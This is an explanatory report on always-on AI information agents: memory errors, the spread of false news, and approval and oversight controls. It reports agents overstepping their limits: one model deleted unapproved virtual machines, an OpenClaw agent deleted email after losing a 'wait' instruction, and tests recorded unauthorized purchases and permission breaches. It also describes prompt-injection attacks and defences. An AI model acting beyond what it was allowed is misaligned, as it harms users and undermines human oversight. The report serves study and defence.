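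Another approach is to filter pages before the model reads them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because these now resemble the persuasion con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email attack that worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. Recognizing such a message is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. An attack can be both a planted claim and an injection, since an agent may do what an attacker wants because it has accepted a false story about what its user needs. OpenAI still uses automated monitors, which it can update quickly when it discovers a new attack.

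Since some attacks will succeed, OpenAI also tries to limit the damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects some customers to lie. OpenAI looks for places where an outsider's text could lead the agent to take a harmful action, such as sending information to a third party, and puts a control between the text and the action.

OpenAI's check on outgoing links is one such control. A web address can carry information to the site that receives the request, so an attacker might try to get an agent to open an address that contains private data. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which it collects without access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, so the agent can open it. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to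 open it. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many of them can redirect a visitor elsewhere and too many warnings would teach people to click through them.

This check could be awkward for monitoring, because the user asked about the newest pages and an index is least likely to contain those. If a regulator published a recall notice an hour ago, the agent might have to wait for an absent user to approve the link or rely on an older page. More importantly, the check doesn't protect against false content on indexed pages.

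Restricting the agent's tools offers firmer protection, because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, about an earlier research agent, explains that the agent could not open or construct arbitrary web addresses, which kept it from leaking data that way even after a successful injection. But each restriction also removes something useful. Restrictions on sending data elsewhere also can't protect the update itself, because the agent must still write to the user. An injection could still make the agent add a false alarm or omit a real recall.

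Users can reduce the risk by giving specific instructions and connecting only the accounts a task needs, as OpenAI advises. Asking them to detect attacks is less reasonable. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, said it was not fair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions, according to VentureBeat. For the parent with the car seat, connecting an email account would let a dot find Tarrowby's recall letter, but it would also expose the rest of the inbox to attack.

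## How does an error spread after the update is sent?

A mistake can remain elsewhere after the user dismisses the update that contained it. The agent may have saved it and may rely on it in the next round of checks. Someone may publish it on a page that other AI systems read, and many people may act on it before a correction appears.

### Into the agent's own memory

A mistake in an agent's record of its earlier findings affects how it judges later pages. Suppose the agent misreads Tarrowby's notice and records that the recall covers T2 seats made between March and August 2024 instead of 2025. The parent's seat was made in June 2025, so the parent ignores the update. A month later, Tarrowby starts sending replacement buckles. The agent checks its notes, concludes that the parent's seat is not affected, and sends nothing. This second error is a miss, so the parent has no update to check.

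OpenAI's dots keep notes of this kind. When dots launched, Search Engine Journal reported from OpenAI's help pages that a dot could save private notes during its unprompted research. Disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading new data from it but did not erase what the dot had already saved. Users could not view or edit individual memories. Resetting the dot would remove a wrong memory, but also every other memory, all conversations and all scheduled tasks.

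In December, OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center for dots, but it does not seem to have given users more control over what dots remember. OpenAI's announcement says the center makes privacy choices easier to understand and manage, but does not mention viewing or correcting memories. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, written after dots reached Plus subscribers, says users still could not delete memories one by one and that disconnecting an app still did not erase them. OpenAI also added a view of what a dot is monitoring, where users can review recent results and delete tasks. A parent could use it to stop a task that keeps producing bad updates, but OpenAI does not say whether deleting a task also deletes the notes the dot made for it.

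Google offers more control in its Gemini app. Paying users in the US can read a summary of what Gemini remembers about them, rewrite or delete any line, and see a history of changes, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* found that the summary had mistaken some of the reviewer's experiments for real interests. People can easily spot such mistakes because they know their own interests, but a parent reading "T2 recall: March to August 2024" would have to open the notice to see the problem. Google has not described a similar control for the notes its information agents keep.

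### How saved errors persist

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI assistant that keeps notes on conversations containing text and pictures. Running on a small model with 4 billion parameters, the assistant gave 467 wrong answers on a benchmark. The researchers corrected one stage of the process at a time and checked whether the answer became correct, which let them trace 394 of the failures to the stage where they began. About 62% began before the assistant wrote its answer: 34% when it searched its notes, 18% when it wrote a note and 10% when it merged an old note with a newer one.

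In one example, the assistant had saved a note that wrongly labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When a user later asked for pictures of frangipani, it returned the wallflower and cited the note as evidence. Asking an agent to justify an update may therefore not expose a saved error, because the mistaken note supports the update.

Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in the notes and compared each one with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. Of 267 answers that became wrong, 209 became right again when the researchers restored the altered fact. Most of the rest were due to chance or also went wrong with the harmless edit. The planted errors did the most damage when no other note contained the correct fact. This is likely to be the case when an agent has found only one page about a model of car seat.

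A saved fact can also go out of date. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into short stored facts. Early in each conversation, someone mentioned that an employee called Alice had become an administrator, a role she later lost. An AI agent then used the stored facts to decide whether to approve her requests for access. When the conversation mentioned that she had lost the role, both products updated their records and the agent wrongly approved none of 16 requests. When the conversation didn't mention the loss, the agent wrongly approved 69% with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

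An information agent has an advantage here because it keeps searching and may find the correction by itself, but finding it may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) describes a test of LightMem, another memory system, on new information that conflicted with an old entry only by implication. The outdated entry was among the three that LightMem ranked as most relevant in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Both the old and new versions then stayed in its memory. Alice's case was easier because the correction was explicit that she had lost the role. News often conflicts with older information only by implication, as in the LightMem test. For example, a notice that "all T2 seats made in 2025 need a new buckle" contradicts the note about 2024 without mentioning it.

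*StaleBench* (2026) found that preferring the most recent entry puts the right entry first when the dates are clean, except for the facts that change most often. However, the old entry usually stays in the model's input and can still affect the answer. When the model could not see the dates, two setups that ranked the same entry first for every question differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly describes agents that recognized the newer information but still let the outdated version influence part of the answer.

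Warning labels did not solve the problem in Kwon's tests either. Marking a memory as "unverified" worked for some models and had no effect on others. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped nearly all the wrong approvals, but only because the agent passed almost every decision to a person, even when the memory was right. An information agent with the same instruction might ask the parent to check every update, which would make it much less useful.

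### From one text to the next

An error spreads further when somebody publishes it. The false story about a Chinese cargo plane began on X, newspapers printed it, and Perplexity's automated account then posted it on X again in more confident words. An agent that reads social media could count Perplexity's post as another report, although the post added no evidence. AI-written websites can have the same effect on a larger scale.

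AI systems seem to respond strongly to this change in wording. Kwon gave five models several versions of the false claim that Alice was an administrator. When the claim was a flat statement, all five approved 81% of her requests, and attributing it to an official "system of record" made no difference. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, they approved between 0% and 40%. But most models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. Journalists often use that word for claims they have not confirmed, so a careful article could still lead an agent to store a rumour as fact.

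Both memory products turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into a definite fact in every trial, while a simple system that stored the original words never did. This is good evidence that rewriting can remove doubt. But Kwon, an independent researcher, built the scenarios by hand, and both products used the same language model to extract facts, so the rates may not hold for news monitoring.

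A qualification is more likely to be lost the more times an update is rewritten. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the phrase "made between March and August 2025", the phrase has a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Once it has been dropped, a writer who sees only the latest version can't restore it.

New errors can also accumulate. In the audit of AI Overviews described earlier, 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages. If three AI systems each summarized the previous one's text and added errors at that rate, about 30% of the final claims would have no basis in the original page. This is only an illustration, and the real figure could be lower if a later system dropped some unsupported claims or went back to the original.

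Errors can also spread through an agent's own notes, because an agent that keeps rewriting its notes is summarizing its own summaries. *KEEPER* (2026) distinguishes between wrong claims that persist, those that return after a correction, and those that merely disappear. A disappearance can look like a successful correction, but the agent has no record that the claim was wrong and may accept it again from another page. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects the agent's behavior from one that the agent also writes into a new note. Deleting the original note would fix the first kind of error, but the second would remain in the new note. Similarly, correcting a newspaper article doesn't correct the blogs that have rewritten it.

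### Why repetition is weak evidence

A common-source error is a mistake that many reports repeat because they all derive from one source. An agent that counts each report as separate evidence will become far too confident. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose the parent's agent starts with a 10% probability that the T2's buckle is defective, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then finds a report that is five times as likely to appear if the buckle is defective as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by 5, giving 5 to 9, or 36%. Two more independent reports of the same strength would each multiply the odds by 5 again, giving 125 to 9, or 93%.

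But if the other two reports copied the first without checking it, they would be equally likely to appear whether or not the buckle was defective. Each multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 36%. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If two bloggers each made a brief check that multiplied the odds by 1.5, the probability would be 56%.

| What the agent has found | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
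|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| One report and two copies | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| One report and two partly checked versions | 11.25 to 9 | 56% |
| Three independent reports | 125 to 9 | 93% |

The mistake also makes an agent slow to accept a denial. Suppose the regulator tests the buckle, finds no fault, and publishes a result that divides the odds of a defect by 20. An agent that had counted the copies as one report would lower its estimate from 36% to about 3%. An agent that had counted them as three independent reports would lower it only from 93% to 41%, and might still describe the defect as disputed.

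Copied reports are hard to recognize because AI rewriting removes identical sentences and can drop links to the original. Shared mistakes may still reveal a copy, but the agent would do better to trace each report to its evidence, such as a laboratory test or a named witness, and count the separate pieces of evidence instead of the articles.

### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

A false news item about United Airlines shows how quickly many people can act on one error. On 10 December 2002, the Chicago Tribune published an article about the bankruptcy of United's parent company. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article apparently appeared in a list of the most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. According to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), the article seems to have contained no date that tied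 it to 2002. A Google News program found the page and indexed it.

On Monday, an employee of Income Securities Advisors, a financial information firm, searched Google for "united bankruptcy 2008" and found the story, according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008). The employee sent a summary and a link to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals. Carvalho and colleagues reconstruct what followed:

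| Time | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The employee sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The shares begin to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The shares reach their lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg publishes United's denial | Trading halted |
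| 11:29 | Bloomberg says that the story dates from 2002 | Trading halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The times are approximate, but the price appears to have reached its lowest point about three minutes before the Bloomberg News headline. Some traders had therefore probably reacted to the employee's summary, and others may have followed the falling price. Much of the recovery also came before the denial, so some buyers may have doubted the story or thought the shares had become too cheap.

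The automated system in this case was a crawler, not a language model. It collected an old page and made it easy to find. A person then decided that the story was current and wrote the summary. An information agent would now do all of this itself. It is unclear whether the crawler also supplied a false date. Schaper, reporting for NPR, said the research firm insisted that Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that its content clearly related to 2002. The story gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12.

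The error also lowered the share prices of airlines that the story wasn't about. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. Including the airline in the story, the five lost about $3.5 billion in market value at the worst point and were still down more than $500 million at the close.

United's shares took more than a week to recover fully. To isolate the effect of the false story, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the share price would have been without it, based on the overall stock market, other airlines and the price of oil. After three trading sessions, the actual price was still further below the estimate than normal variation would explain. It reached the estimate only on the seventh day after the event.

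By then, the truth had been public for days. Carvalho and colleagues considered three explanations: how easily investors could trade the shares, doubts about the quality of information on United, and worries about banks just before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The evidence supported none of them. Their model explained only about 40% of the usual movement in United's share price, and this was a single event in a month when investors were unusually nervous. The case still suggests that even a correction everyone can read may not immediately undo the effects of a false report.

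Information agents could make such reactions more uniform. Suppose 1,000 shareholders follow the news separately and each misreads 5% of stories. On a typical story, about 50 of them get it wrong, and the other 950 can buy what those 50 sell. If all 1,000 instead rely on one agent that misreads 5% of stories, they all get the same false update on about one story in 20. The average error rate is the same, but a sudden fall in price is much more likely. Real agents would be less uniform, because they check at different times and tailor updates to each user.

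A stock exchange can also halt trading while people find out what happened. There is no such pause when parents read that a car seat is dangerous, and a few thousand of them could buy all of a competitor's seats in the shops in a day.

### Why corrections arrive late

A newspaper can edit an article in place, and everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new version. An update that the agent has already sent stays the same, both on the user's phone and in any message the user forwarded it in. If the update links to its source, the user may open the link and find a page that no longer matches it.

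The user will learn of the correction only if the agent reads the page again, detects the change, classifies it as relevant and sends a second update. Any of these steps can fail. The parent asked to hear about recalls, and an article saying there was no recall after all doesn't obviously qualify. A filter against repeats might also block the amended article. Newspapers often publish corrections at the bottom of a page or in a separate column, where the agent may not look.

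The United case shows how much even short delays matter. The shares reached their lowest point about seven minutes after the employee sent the summary, and the denial appeared 16 minutes after the low. An agent that checked at 11:00, 11:15 and 11:30 could have found the false story when the shares were at their lowest and the denial half an hour later. Someone who sold 100 shares at $3.00 would have received $300, but the same shares were worth about $1,125 when trading resumed.

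Even a prompt correction won't reach everyone who read the false update. Suppose an agent sends a false update and then a correction to 1,000 people, and each person has a 60% chance of opening each message, independently of the other. About 600 people will read the false claim, and about 240 of them will never see the correction. People who heard the claim from a friend won't get the correction unless the friend passes it on. Sending a correction to everyone who received the original would help, but it couldn't reverse what people had already done because of the error, such as making a sale or throwing away a car seat.

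### Could agents catch errors sooner?

An agent can read far more pages than a person, so it could notice a contradiction that its user would miss. In the United case, an agent could have searched for other reports of the bankruptcy and found only articles from 2002. It could also have compared the 97-cent share price in the article with the current price, which would have exposed the mistake before United issued a denial.

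Kwon's experiments give some support to this argument. When the agent could check its false memory against a staff directory, it made no wrong decisions on any of the three models tested, and it no longer had to pass decisions to a person. But Kwon designed the directory to be correct, and a second source that had copied the error would have confirmed it.

The benefit of reading more sources depends on how independent they are. Suppose each independent source has a 30% chance of containing evidence that a report is false. An agent that reads five of them has an 83% chance of finding such evidence. If all five repeat the same article, the chance stays at 30%. Soon after a story breaks, the agent may find only copies of the same article.

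Agents from different companies could partly check each other, since their search systems often use different sites. But an agent that spots an error normally tells only its own user, so everyone else has to wait for someone to publish the correction. The chatbot tests described earlier don't show whether agents would do better than human readers in the first hour after a story breaks.

An agent that compares sources before sending an update would probably stop some errors that now spread. But the extra checks take time, and Google has promised updates the moment new information is available. A person waiting for concert tickets may prefer the faster service, while a shareholder who sold United at $3.00 would have been much better off with a correct update half an hour later.

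## What changes when the agent may act on what it finds?

An agent that only sends updates leaves the next step to the user. If it wrongly reports that a recall covers the parent's Tarrowby T2, the parent can check the update or ignore it. If the agent has already ordered a new seat because of the same mistake, someone has to reverse the order, and the shop may refuse to take the seat back.

The table lists six actions, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

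| Action | Example | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the parent that a recall covers the seat | Ignore the update |
| Draft | Fill in the form for a replacement buckle | Delete the draft |
| Book | Reserve a free appointment to have the seat inspected | Cancel before the deadline |
| Send | Submit the form with the parent's address and serial number | Send a correction, though the recipient keeps the information |
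| Buy | Order a new seat for $300 | Return it, if the seller allows returns |
| Delete | Clear out old emails about the seat, including the receipt | Restore a copy, if one exists |

The order can change with the terms of an action. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so a deleted receipt may be easier to recover than $300 spent in a final sale. The user also has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it. The parent would soon see a $300 charge, but might not miss the receipt until they needed it for a warranty claim.

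Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Fortune (2026) that tracking news was a reasonable job for an always-on agent to do overnight. But he compared such agents to a toddler that someone has to watch.

### What dots may do

OpenAI's limits on a dot's actions depend on who started the work. A dot's unprompted research is read-only, so its research tools can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom to act. According to OpenAI's help pages, as reported by Search Engine Journal, neither those rules nor the dot can override the limits on unprompted research.

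Once a user assigns a task, a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, may use its browser, its cloud computer and connected apps. It has built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own about which actions need approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

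A dot needs approval to make any purchase or fill in a saved login. In December, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot check out for Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI says the user reviews every purchase and that neither the dot nor the shop sees the actual card details.

OpenAI has used approvals in this way since Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* warned that the model could make mistakes that are hard to reverse, and listed confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of the safeguards.

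The read-only limit is stronger than the confirmation policy because it takes away the tools. A model that has no way to send an email can't send one by mistake. The confirmation policy is a set of written instructions in the model's input, and the model can fail to follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two advantages of putting the policy in the input: OpenAI can update the policy quickly when it finds a problem, and developers can adapt it to their own products.

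Even with the read-only limit, a dot can still save a mistake in its notes and act on it later in an assigned task.

Google has said little about actions beyond a brief mention in May, and the examples it has described in detail all end with a notification.

### When should an agent ask?

Asking costs the user time and attention, while acting alone risks a loss if the agent's information is wrong. An agent should act alone only if:

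p × L < c

Here p is the chance that the information is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the recall, a new seat costs $300 with no refund, and an interruption costs the parent the equivalent of $1. Buying without asking has an expected loss of $15 (0.05 × $300), which is more than $1, so the agent should ask. Booking a free inspection appointment that the parent can cancel at no charge has an expected loss of zero, so the agent can book it and tell the parent afterwards.

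Free cancellation only helps if someone cancels in time. The table below uses the same 5% error rate and $1 cost of asking. In the last two rows, the assumed chance that the user forgets to cancel an unwanted booking is 10%.

| Action | Average loss if the information is wrong | Expected loss | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable seat for $300 | $300 | $15 | Yes |
| Free appointment, no penalty for missing it | $0 | $0 | No |
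| Free appointment with a $50 fee for missing it | $5 | $0.25 | No |
| $300 hotel room with free cancellation until the day before | $30 | $1.50 | Yes |

At a 5% error rate, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $20. To justify buying the $300 seat without asking, it would need an error rate below one in 300. There is no published error rate for these agents, so any rate used here is a guess. The agent's own estimate is least useful when it has misunderstood a page, because it may be confident and wrong.

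Asking can also cost much more than $1 if the user is asleep. Say a sale that takes $100 off the seat ends overnight, and there is a 20% chance that the parent wakes up too late. Waiting for approval then costs an average of $21 ($20 in lost savings and $1 for the interruption), which is more than the $15 expected loss from buying without approval. The rule would let the agent buy, but OpenAI would still require approval. OpenAI's stricter approach makes sense while the error rate is unknown, because if the rate were 10% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be $30 and the agent should wait.

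### How often do models ask?

OpenAI tests whether its models follow the confirmation policy when they operate a computer. OpenAI gave these scores in its GPT-5.6 safety report, shown here as percentages:

| Type of action | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communication | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| General confirmation | 94% | 94% | 93% |

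The models scored nearly perfectly on payments and important messages, but the general score has hardly changed across these versions. OpenAI doesn't explain how it scores each case. If the general score means that GPT-5.5 asks for permission in 94% of the cases where it should, an agent facing 50 such cases a year would act without permission about three times.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the model asks about the actions people care about most, but worried that it might not ask about actions nobody had thought to test.

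OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test, which measured what the models actually did. Astra is the model that powered dots at launch. OpenAI gave it and earlier models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales tools. Each task had a safe way to finish, but OpenAI added ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions to provoke mistakes. It then compared the results with and without the confirmation policy:

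| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

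The policy greatly reduced Sol's mistakes but only slightly reduced Astra's, which were already far fewer without it. These tasks were designed to cause trouble, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases when instructed to ask before buying, so a written rule is not enough protection for purchases. The payment system should also refuse any order the user hasn't approved. OpenAI has not explained whether Wallet does this.

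OpenAI tested dots on a harder selection of these tasks, with a confirmation policy written for agents that work for long periods and start tasks themselves. The severe failure rate was 0.84%. This isn't directly comparable with Astra's 3.0% because that figure includes less serious outcomes.

Another test more closely matched the case of an agent acting on a bad update. OpenAI gave dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, then looked at whether they checked the evidence and stayed within the user's permission. It recorded no failures in 151 tasks, which is encouraging, although a true failure rate of up to about 2% could also produce that result by chance. The tasks were also synthetic, and checking the evidence helps less when every available page repeats the same false report. Prompt injection could also trigger an unwanted action,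 but none of 16,600 attack emails succeeded against dots in a separate test.

### How often do they go too far?

An agent can ask for permission and then do more than the user allowed. Standing instructions make this more likely, because the user's wishes may change during the weeks or months the agent is working.

OpenAI ran 49 tests in which the situation changed while a dot was working, for example because the user withdrew permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of them, including all 17 in which permission explicitly changed. The other four were partly ambiguous.

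Dots had more trouble when they had to work out the limits of their permission from context. In this test, a dot completed a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Dots went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. A moderate breach might be carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, or editing a shared document. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

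A longer series should have a higher rate because it offers more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate was higher, so each task may also become riskier as the series gets longer, although some of the difference could be chance. A dot that monitors recalls, books appointments and handles the parent's email for a year would do far more than twelve tasks.

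Records of coding work at OpenAI contain more serious examples. In one, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI found that Sol took actions of this severity more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely, and attributed part of the increase to Sol's greater persistence. In a later simulation of the same kind of work, Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol.

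OpenAI reports that, in tests, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to take action when the user was only asking a question. This was rarely serious in coding, but it matters for monitoring because a user who says "keep me updated on any recall" is asking for information, not giving the agent permission to contact the manufacturer.

An agent can also lose an instruction to wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent running on OpenClaw, software for always-on assistants, to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. As Willison (2026) describes, the agent started clearing out old mail and ignored her repeated requests to stop. With only tools for reading mail,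 it could not have removed anything, even after losing the instruction.

### What the user can't see in an approval request

A typical approval request describes the action but doesn't show whether the agent's reason for it is true. Suppose an agent asks a parent, "Order a new car seat for $300?" The parent can check the price, the model and the shop, but these checks won't reveal that the agent has confused the T2 with the T20. The parent may even take the request as further evidence that the old seat is dangerous.

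The earlier calculation assumed that the user would catch every mistake. If the user catches only a share q of them, asking saves an average of q × p × L. For the $300 seat, a parent who catches half the mistakes saves $7.50 per request, well above the $1 cost of the interruption. A parent who catches 5% saves only 75 cents, which is less than the interruption costs, but buying without asking still has an expected loss of $15. The agent would have to verify the recall first or not buy the seat.

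The mistake could be easier to catch if the request included the reason, such as "The notice covers T2 seats made between March and August 2025, and your label says June 2025." The parent could then compare the model name and dates. A link to the notice would let them check whether the agent had read it correctly.

### When an agent asks too often

People who receive many requests may start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent sends ten requests a month, one of which contains a mistake. If the user reads 90% of them and catches every mistake they read, the bad request has a 10% chance of being approved. If the agent also asks about 90 harmless actions, and the user gets tired and reads only 20% of all requests, that chance rises to 80%.

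The reading rates in this example are invented, but the same thing happens whenever extra requests reduce the attention each one gets. An agent that asks before booking a free appointment therefore takes a moment of the parent's time and may also make the parent less careful when it later asks to spend $300.

Unnecessary questions also delay the work. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. In a chat, the user can answer within seconds, but an agent that asks at midnight may wait until morning for a reply.

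In December, OpenAI announced that dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, while still checking before important actions. The announcement included no data on how many requests dots made before or after the change, how often users approved them, or whether people read requests less carefully as they gain experience with a dot. A company would need to measure that last effect to know whether it had found the right balance between asking and acting.

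The change could reduce approval fatigue, but it requires a dot to judge what an earlier approval covers. Suppose the parent lets a dot send the seat's serial number and their home address to Tarrowby in March. In May, the dot finds a website that offers to handle recall claims and asks for the same details. The parent approved sending them to Tarrowby, but not to this website. The dot has to infer the difference from context, as it did in the tests with a long series of tasks.

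A second AI model can make some of these decisions. OpenAI's Auto-review checks certain actions before they happen and blocks those it considers unsafe, so the user has fewer to review. In OpenAI's tests, on examples in which a dot tried to do something the user hadn't allowed, Auto-review generally performed well but did slightly worse when the user's permission was ambiguous. It may therefore also struggle with the claims website.

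Users can settle some of these cases in advance with a custom rule. The parent could let the dot send forms to Tarrowby's website without asking, but require approval for every other recipient. The dot would then no longer have to guess what the parent meant in March, though it could still fail to follow the rule.

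## What oversight works for a task nobody is watching?

An agent can wait for the user's approval before making a purchase, but its updates usually arrive before anyone has checked them. The user then has to catch mistakes by opening the sources, and catch failures by noticing that an expected update never came. Evidence from web search and older alarm systems suggests people are not good at either.

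### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

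The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten words or more, but only 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may need only a one-sentence answer. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison, but it could be slightly low because Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary.

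Suppose 5% of an agent's updates are wrong and the user opens the links in 1% of all updates. The user would open the links in a wrong update about once in 2,000 updates, or once every five and a half years at one update a day. People who have asked to hear about a recall have more reason to open a link than people who look up a recipe, but even a user who opened the links in 10% of updates would take more than six months to reach a wrong one.

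Links can also influence people who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomized experiment on a nationally representative US sample.

Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but adding links and citations increased their trust, even when the links were wrong or made up. A link therefore protects the parent only if they open it, and may otherwise make a false update more convincing.

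### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without the aid. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when their other instruments contradicted it.

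Those students had the instruments in front of them, but the parent would have to visit the regulator's site to find a recall the agent missed. A parent who used to check the site every month may well stop after setting up an agent. This is a reasonable way to save time while the agent works, but if the agent stops working, nobody is checking for recalls.

Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a system. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, some of them false. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, these participants would respond to about a quarter of all alarms and ignore many real ones.

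The same behavior would make the agent in the earlier example much less useful. That agent detected 95% of real developments but sent so many false alarms that only 16% of its updates were right. A user who responded to 16% of the updates, without being able to tell which were real, would act on about 15% of real developments. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to about 62%. Even if this required a stricter threshold that lowered detection to 80%, the user would still act on about 49%, so an agent that misses more developments can sometimes be more useful.

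An update contains more information than an alarm tone, and a user who reads it can often tell whether it matters. So the calculation fits best when people dismiss notifications without reading them.

### Why silence is hard to supervise

ChatGPT's research tasks send alerts only when something changes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. Most users would want this, but a task with nothing to report then looks the same as one that has stopped.

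OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says a task may pause because it is inactive, because it needs the user to do something, or because the user archived or deleted the chat in which they created it. A parent who clears out old chats in March could therefore switch off the recall monitoring by accident and hear nothing about a recall in May. The page tells users to check the list of scheduled tasks if one stops responding, but it doesn't mention a notification when a task pauses.

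OpenAI also doesn't define "inactive". If it covers tasks that haven't sent an update in a long time, tasks that watch for rare events would be the most likely to pause, because they normally send few updates. A task that relies on a connected app can also fail if the app loses its authorization.

Suppose 1,000 parents who own recalled seats have each set up monitoring. For 200 of them, the task has paused without their noticing. When it is running, the agent finds 90% of recalls. Then 720 parents get an update, 200 hear nothing because the task has paused, and 80 hear nothing because the agent missed the recall. A message confirming that each task is still running would help the 200 but could falsely reassure the 80.

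### Controls and their costs

The controls below catch different failures. The last column covers what Google and OpenAI have described publicly.

| Control | Failure it catches | Cost | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and quoted passages | Stale items, unsupported claims, lost qualifications | Longer updates | Google announced links; a dot's user can ask for links |
| Two independent origins | Common-source errors, some planted claims | Delay, and misses when there is only one origin | Neither company describes such a rule |
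| "Unconfirmed" label | Rumours presented as fact | Some attention | Users can ask a dot for one |
| Digest | Too many interruptions | Up to a day's delay if daily | Yes, in ChatGPT |
| Status report | Tasks that have stopped | A regular message with no news | Users can schedule one in ChatGPT |
| Correction notice | False updates already sent | Another notification | Neither company describes one |
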